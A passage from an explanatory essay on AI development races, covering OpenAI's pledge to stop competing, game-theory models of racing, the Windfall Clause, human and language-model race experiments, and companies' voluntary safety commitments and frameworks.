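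The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had the power to contest the change but accepted a revised plan in October 2025. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware set a similar condition when it finished its review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The pledge thus survived the restructuring and now has some support from the memorandum, and California can take disputes over that agreement to court in San Francisco.

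That support has gaps. Not For Private Gain argues that the pledge would legally bind the new corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including changes to the corporation's mission but not to the Charter.

The restructuring also affects who would decide whether to stop. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice, which is some evidence that a body with a duty to the mission can slow a company down. But abandoning a race to help a competitor is a much larger step than delaying a product. OpenAI has not publicly explained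 how broadly it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors would have to disregard investors' losses when deciding whether to honour the pledge. The same people also fill most seats on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the corporation's board a year after the agreement.

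The five principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat OpenAI's pledge to stop competing. In them, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but collaborating for a period is a weaker commitment than the pledge. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work, although the OpenAI Charter was still online with the pledge intact. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it remained committed to the pledge and to explain what it had done to prepare.

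The pledge therefore still stands on paper in 2026, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has a procedure for carrying it out.

### What makes cooperation likelier

A company may sincerely want to cooperate even when its incentives discourage it. Askell and Brundage, both then at OpenAI, and Hadfield addressed this problem in their 2019 paper. They describe responsible development as ensuring that a system has an acceptably low risk of harming users or society and, ideally, that it does some good. This can mean more testing, a later release or abandoning a project, all of which cost money.

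Askell and colleagues also argue that companies may avoid these costs because buyers lack information. If customers cannot tell a well-tested AI system from a poorly tested one, a company that tests carefully has higher costs than its rival but cannot charge more.

The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table illustrates them by changing one number at a time in the original two-lab game, assuming that both labs are selfish.

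| Factor | Example | Effect on lab A |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A becomes surer that B will slow | None, because racing still pays one point more |
| Shared upside | Both slowing pays 6 each instead of 4 | A slows if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 3 instead of 5 | A slows if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone pays 2.5 instead of 1 | A slows if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to race |
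| Shared downside | Both racing pays 0.5 each instead of 2 | A slows if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to race |

Greater shared upside or a lower advantage from racing alone turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which trust starts to matter. Low exposure and shared downside, on their own, produce a game of chicken, in which each lab would rather give way than have both race, but would like the other to give way first. More trust then makes racing more attractive, because a lab that expects its rival to slow down can take advantage by racing.

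The factors work better together. If the payoff from racing alone is only 3, raising the payoff from slowing alone from 1 to 1.5 reduces the confidence A needs from 50 to 33 per cent. Lowering the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1.5 has the same effect. This is an argument for changing the payoff from racing alone before building trust.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies:

- Companies and researchers can correct mistaken beliefs about the prospects for cooperation. A lab that wrongly assumes its rivals don't care about safety has too little trust, and one that underestimates an accident's effect on the whole industry sees too little shared downside.
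- Companies can work together on research and engineering problems, particularly in safety. If a joint project makes testing cheaper, a careful company gives up less by doing it, so its exposure falls and the shared upside grows.
- They can open more of their work to outside oversight and feedback. This gives rivals a reason for trust that a signature on a set of principles does not provide.
- Governments, customers and the industry itself can reward high safety standards. If large buyers refuse untested systems, for instance, a company gains less by skipping the tests.

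Only the last strategy directly reduces the advantage of racing alone, which is what makes the original game a dilemma. It is also the closest to a binding rule and, like one, is weaker if some companies can find customers or countries that do not insist on the standard. The other strategies are easier for companies to begin without waiting for a government, but they do most of their good once racing alone is less advantageous.

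### Sharing the winnings

Another way to change the payoffs is to share the winner's profits. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. A company might agree because the promise would earn goodwill immediately and, since a windfall is unlikely, would have a low expected cost. Companies would also be more willing to sign before anyone knew which of them would have to pay.

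The payment could rise with profits in brackets, as income tax does. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. With illustrative rates of 0, 1 and 20 per cent, it would owe $809 billion:

| Part of the year's profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% | $9 billion |
| From $1 trillion to $5 trillion | 20% | $800 billion |

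The company would keep about $4.2 trillion, or 84 per cent of its profit, which would still leave it plenty of reason to race.

In the 2013 model, a smaller prize does not by itself make teams more careful. If the prize shrinks by 16 per cent, the expected gain and the expected loss from cutting precautions also shrink by 16 per cent, so the team makes the same choice. In reality, people at the company would also fear dying in a catastrophe. This fear does not shrink with the prize, so a smaller prize could make them somewhat more careful.

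The clause has a clearer effect if the losing team cares about the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues showed that the clause then works like lower enmity. If a rival values the donations as highly as its own profits, losing is worth $809 billion to it instead of nothing, and enmity falls from 1 to about 0.84. For two equally placed teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to about 60 per cent. A rival that cares only about its own profits gains nothing from the donations and races as before. To influence such a rival, part of the windfall would have to go to the losing companies, which would make the clause less useful to the public.

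Such a clause would also not affect today's commercial race. Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $68 billion, which would be below the example's first threshold even if all of it were profit.

OpenAI tried a related idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised any profits above the cap to its nonprofit. Mint puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, which would be $100 billion on $1 billion. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to avoid an incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous as a result. OpenAI also put the nonprofit in charge of governing AGI and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, which left open the possibility of never selling it.

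OpenAI gave up these limits to raise capital. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business without caps. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI. In April 2026, Willison observed that the clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights once AGI was achieved also appeared to be gone.

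The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the cap in return for 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain fears that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The old arrangement also gave the nonprofit a reason to want very large profits, but it limited what investors could gain from them. The public may still receive a large share of OpenAI's gains, but the returns of the investors who finance the race are no longer limited.

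## 2020 to 2026: repeated races, from simulated firms to human players

A developer decides how careful to be with every new AI model, and between those decisions it can see what its rivals have done. From 2020, The Anh Han of Teesside University and his colleagues built models of the race in which developers make this choice many times, unlike in the 2013 model. In 2026, two experiments had people and then language models play a version of the same game.

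### How the repeated race works

*To regulate or not*, by Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, describes a race between two teams for supremacy in some field of AI. A team that develops safely moves one step per round and pays for its precautions. A team that skips them avoids that cost and moves faster, at 1.5 steps per round in the main example. The first team to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000 points, which the teams split if they finish together. They also earn a small income from sales each round.

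Skipping precautions can lead to a disaster that wipes out everything a team has earned. The chance of a disaster grows with the share of rounds in which the team played unsafe. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it.

Some teams always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. The simulation has a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs. From time to time, one team compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy, rather than calculating the best one. With the settings in most of the paper's examples, a team that sees another earning ten points more per round adopts its strategy about 73 per cent of the time. Strategies that earn more therefore spread, whether or not they are good for the population.

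### Why unsafe play can win

Two safe teams finish after 100 rounds and get 5,000 points each, or 50 per round. Two unsafe teams finish in two thirds of the time, so they get 75 points each per round if they avoid disaster. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 points per round, if it avoids disaster. The table shows one team's expected points per round at different levels of danger, excluding income from sales.

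| Chance of disaster for a team that is always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At 60 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping precautions earns a team 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival and 30 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. Both teams therefore skip them and get 30 each, though each would have got 50 if both had taken them.

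At 70 per cent, the race becomes an assurance game, because a team whose rival plays safe now earns more by playing safe too (50 points against 45). But safe play is the better choice only if the team is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will play safe, and unsafe play still spreads in the simulation. A strategy tends to take over if it earns more than the alternative when half the population uses it, and in such a population safe players average 25 points and unsafe players about 34.

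More generally, if unsafe teams move *s* times as fast as safe ones, the teams are better off if all play safe once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe play spreads only once the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, unsafe play wins even though it puts the teams that choose it in great danger and every team would earn more if all played safe.

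Copying the opponent does not help in a short race. A team that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round, and matching the rival's speed from then on only keeps the gap from growing. Adding competitors makes the problem worse, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 per cent, while the lower one stays at 33.

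### When a rule would do harm

At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two unsafe teams each earn 67.5 points per round. A rule that forced both to be careful would cut this by about a quarter, to 50. Han and his co-authors call the range below 33 per cent the innovation zone and warn that regulation there would reduce welfare. Above 78 per cent, a rule would change little because teams are already careful. Regulators therefore need to know how dangerous a race is before they step in, but they often don't know this when the technology is new.

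The warning depends on the model measuring welfare as the average earnings of the teams in the race. Suppose that each team's disaster also makes outsiders lose ten times what the team itself loses. Speed would then benefit everyone together only if the chance of disaster were below about 3 per cent, instead of 33. The teams' own incentives would stay the same, so unsafe play would still win between 3 and 78 per cent, even though it would be worse for everyone together. An extension in the paper lets a disaster hurt the other team in the race, but this leaves both thresholds for a short race unchanged, because a safe team that has already lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose.

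In this model, speed also only makes the prize arrive sooner. Two unsafe teams split the same 10,000 points as two safe ones, but they finish sooner, in 67 rounds. Because the model measures earnings per round, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything looks worth taking. If only the total prize mattered, both teams would do better if they were safe, whatever the level of danger.

When the finish is very far off, the prize hardly matters and teams depend on their sales. In the paper's example, two safe teams then earn 1 point each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2, because they save the cost of precautions. Suppose inspectors catch an unsafe team in half of all rounds, and it sells nothing in those rounds. Two unsafe teams now average 1.5 points each before any disaster, which still leaves them better off than two safe teams if the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Yet safe play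 spreads at every level of danger, because safe teams win customers from rivals that are caught. Han and his co-authors conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in such a race. But the teams' gain is the money they save on safety, so the advice is sound only if nobody outside the race bears the risk.

### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

A regulator who can't tell a harmless race from a dangerous one could let the teams decide whether to accept a rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues added this option to the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). Their earlier work had punished all unsafe play, which also slowed races in the innovation zone. Now two teams can agree before they start that both will develop safely, and only a team that signs and then develops unsafely faces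 a penalty. A team that openly refuses to sign can take risks without being punished.

The agreement takes effect only if both teams sign. If one refuses, a team that was willing to sign generally skips precautions too. At a 60 per cent chance of disaster, a signer gets 50 points against another signer and 30 against a refuser, while a refuser gets 30 against anyone. Apart from a small deduction for committing, signing is never worse, so it spreads. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, refusers get 67.5 against anyone and signers only 50 against each other, so refusing spreads. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the danger, because the teams' own earnings lead them to sign in the more dangerous race and refuse in the less dangerous one.

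Teams are still tempted to cheat, because one that signs and then skips its precautions can expect 60 points against an honest signer. The penalty has to take this gain away. In the simulation, a penalty slows the cheater, but imposing it also slows the honest team. If the cheater's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest team's drops from 1 to 0.7, the honest team is now faster. If punishing instead lowers the honest team's speed by a full step per round, that team stops while the cheater keeps moving. Han and colleagues found that cheaters can survive when punishing slows the honest team this much, and suggested damaging cheaters' public reputation as another way to punish them.

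An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, so the honest team doesn't have to sacrifice anything to punish the cheater. The penalty still has to be large enough. In the dilemma range, reducing the cheater's speed by 0.5, which only brings it down to a safe team's speed, produced less safety than reducing it by 1.

This arrangement combines a rule with self-interest. It is stronger than a promise by one company, such as OpenAI's pledge to stop competing, which has no second signatory and no set penalty. But teams sign only when the danger to themselves is large. In the earlier example, where outsiders lose ten times as much as the team, every team would refuse to sign even if the race had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which is far too risky for the public.

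Han and colleagues also compare AI with vaccines. A company that hurries a vaccine through its trials cannot profit from it until regulators approve it, whereas the winner of an AI race could in most cases release its product without approval. Requiring approval before release would reduce the reward for cutting corners without asking competitors to punish each other.

### Two people, a prize and a private risk

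Real people might not copy success mechanically, as simulated players do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and had them play rival technology companies in pairs. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so neither player knew which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

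Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for instance, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

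From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play safe more often with the higher maximum. They had also predicted that players' attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would affect how they played, but they found no significant relationship.

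The payoffs may help explain why the higher risk made no difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even with the 90 per cent maximum. A player who makes one such choice can expect about 99 points with that maximum and 103 with the 60 per cent maximum, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Both groups therefore had nearly the same reason to play unsafe at least once.

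The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

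### Following the rival

Since neither prediction held, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. An opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe to 65 per cent. This estimate applies to players who had just played safe and were in an average position in the race.

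The size of the effect is uncertain. Another analysis, planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, allows some pairs to be more inclined to unsafe play than others. Its coefficient is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), which multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Both figures are associations, because a player's current choice depends on everything that has happened so far, not just the last round. Still, the experiment matched opponents at random, so they had little reason to behave alike unless they were reacting to each other.

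The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of a player's lead reduced their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. But the same analysis implies that players who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. When the analysis leaves out how each player began the race, the effect of a lead is not significant even when both players had just played safe.

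If people follow their rivals, trust matters in such a race, as it does in an assurance game. A company that sees a competitor cutting corners becomes more likely to do the same, and visible restraint could spread the same way. The simulated players that Fernández Domingos and Han built for comparison also follow their rivals, starting either safe or unsafe and then copying the opponent's last move. But when the simulation rewards success strongly, unsafe play nearly takes over at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and nearly disappears at 90 per cent, while people behaved the same at both levels. To fit the human data, the researchers had to weaken imitation so much that a player who sees another earning ten points more copies that player only about 52 per cent of the time.

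The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2, and participants received £2 for taking part plus a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes of play. They had no investors or employees to answer to and no reputation to lose. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to competition than of how much risk a company would accept.

A more basic limit is that a player's unsafe choices never endangered anyone else, so the experiment could not show whether concern for the public or belief in a shared danger makes people slow down. It also had no penalties or agreements. The researchers suggest testing transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in future versions, which would bring the experiment closer to the choices that AI companies and governments face.

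### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other five came from smaller, cheaper lines: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People, at 56 per cent, were closest to GPT-5.4-nano, but the two followed different patterns of play. In a statistical model trained to predict each player's next move, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

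Some models also reacted much more strongly than people to the stated risk. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe 100 per cent of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 54 per cent of the time at the highest.

People varied more than any of the models. The researchers sorted 760 records of play, 340 of them from people, into eleven common patterns, and the human records fell into all eleven. 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns, and nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. Part of this difference comes from the comparison, since 60 records from one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than like 60 different people.

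Instructions about risk affected the models' play far more than people's own risk preferences affected theirs. In some races, Pham and colleagues told the model that it was playing the role of an executive with a certain attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a sentence in the prompt can change a model's play from cautious to reckless, the models' choices are weak evidence of what a company's managers would do.

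The study also extended the race to three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. The 2020 model implies that more competitors make unsafe play harder to prevent, but the results show no steady increase:

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is weak evidence against the 2020 prediction because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

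The larger races also show how hard it is to measure a fear of falling behind. With no description of an executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, much as the human study's title would suggest. When the prompt described a bold executive, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Unsafe players move faster, so those most inclined to take risks are more likely to be in the lead. Pham and colleagues therefore suspect that being ahead did not cause the extra risk-taking.

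It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their full comprehension test on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when working out how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but they did not take the full test, so a low rate of unsafe play could reflect caution, a misunderstanding of the payoffs or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

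## 2023 to early 2026: voluntary safety pledges and how rivalry changed them

In the 2026 race experiment, people were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so. Companies behaved similarly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next three years, they also made public promises about safety and later rewrote some of them to take their rivals into account.

### How ChatGPT changed its rivals' schedules

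Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots before ChatGPT came out. Two Google researchers had pressed the company to release one years earlier and quit after management stalled, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept it in testing because he did not want to set off a race, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* in 2024. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's decision delayed the race by a few months at most and, Perrigo thinks, probably cost the company billions of dollars.

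Google's reaction is better documented. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and a panel of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to review the company's AI projects. A New York Times story reprinted in the Deccan Herald described slides with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for the search chatbot but set a lower standard for other products, for which it would try to limit hateful and toxic output rather than prevent it.

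Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft presented its own AI search engine the next day. *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* (Victor) reports that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed", which meant a legal review could start and end in a day. Google overruled an internal risk assessment in March, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*.

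Google disputes part of this account. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president, testified at the company's antitrust trial that Bard's early errors did not show that Google had rushed it out to beat Microsoft. She said the technology was young and made mistakes, which was why Google had hesitated to release it. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* rejects her account because Google announced Bard less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event, with no product for the public to use. The timing and the slides are good evidence that a rival changed Google's schedule, but weaker evidence that this made Bard less safe, since Google first gave it only to selected testers.

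### The call for a six-month pause

In an open letter published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

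Asking every lab to stop together was a sensible answer to a collective action problem, because no lab would have had to stop alone. But the letter did not provide for an inspector, and outsiders could not see what a lab was training. Even the lab might not know whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4 until after training it.

No leading lab announced a pause, no government imposed one, and in July Musk launched a new competitor, xAI. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet their labs kept developing AI. Perhaps each thought the danger was too small to justify stopping, or doubted that the others would stop. In the two-lab game, either belief would be enough to keep both labs racing.

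### Promises to governments

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple joined in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, explain, there were eight commitments:

- have internal and external teams test models for dangerous capabilities
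- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests
- research AI's risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

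Some of this work takes time, but none of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could avoid it by staying slightly behind the leader. The September version closed this loophole by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so outsiders had little to check.

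Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum lets rivals share information about risks and publishes technical reports on safety practices. This can make precautions less burdensome, as Askell and colleagues hoped joint research would. But the Forum is poorly placed to police AI companies because it is made up of the companies it would have to judge.

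At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that they agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and add the necessary safeguards. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. This was the closest that competitors from several continents had come to a joint promise to stop under certain conditions.

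However, each company chose its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it. Outsiders could mainly check whether a company had published a framework, and the commitments set no penalty for a missing or incomplete one. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, had no published framework, and urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

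### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under such a framework, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to specific safeguards if a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company has to wait until they are.

For example, Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could help people with limited expertise make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic put them into effect in May 2025.

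OpenAI has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

These promises depend on measurements that are often unclear. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company under more pressure could use the same uncertainty to justify not applying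 them.

The company also makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the group's advice, under the oversight of a board committee. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues examined which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and concluded that it does not guarantee any risk mitigation (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, 2025).

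### The race to the top

Amodei expected Anthropic's policy to affect other companies too. If one company shows that a safeguard is practical, customers, employees and governments may begin to expect it from everyone, and rivals will have a reason to match it. He calls this a "race to the top". He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". In the two-lab game, this would mean lowering the payoff from racing alone until it no longer exceeded the payoff from slowing together.

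Other companies copied the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and was, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the third company to adopt a framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic says that some competitors adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons, and that the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

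Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI also presented its first framework as a way of meeting its White House commitments, and most other companies adopted theirs after governments asked for them in Seoul. Governments may therefore have done as much as competition to spread these frameworks.

It was also relatively easy to copy. Anthropic says it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone without too great a burden, but doubts it could do the same at the next levels. The evidence for a race to the top therefore comes mostly from precautions that did not force a company to give up its competitive position, which is a much easier test than a six-month delay would be.

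Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the field for its example to influence other companies. Its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model at its release in March 2024, and critics told Perrigo that building such models adds to the competitive pressure. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He thought governments had to ensure that companies did not set their own thresholds.

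### What the companies do if a rival is less careful

A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do risks the worst payoff in the game. Competitor clauses reduce that risk by letting a company relax its standards when a rival is less careful, but they also make the promise weakest when rivals are most reckless.

| Policy | What would set off the clause | What the company could do | Conditions |
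|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | In that example, AI must help to stop the bad actor |
| Anthropic, second version (2024) | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Make a strong case to the US government for regulation |
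| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 and April 2026) | None stated | No specific action stated | None stated |

OpenAI's trigger is fairly easy to observe because it requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic's second version required only a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's Charter had promised to help a careful rival that was close to success, but its later clause was a response to a careless one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the later clause from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

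The conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offer some protection because they require OpenAI to stay more careful than the company it is responding to. But the condition on overall risk gets easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, a second adds less risk than the first did. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

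Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 states that adopting certain safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and the April 2026 version keeps this passage. The company had already given its reason in February 2025, when it called security a "collective-action problem" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Securing one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from another company. This is a sound argument for a common standard. However, the passage does not commit the company to announcing when it relies on the argument, so outsiders might never know.

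### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter than the one that replaced it on 24 February 2026. The company had written that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry.

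Its remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promises depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
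- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to pause in a close race if even one competitor is careless. The second is especially hard to trigger. If Anthropic had four competitors in such a race, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be only 41 per cent.

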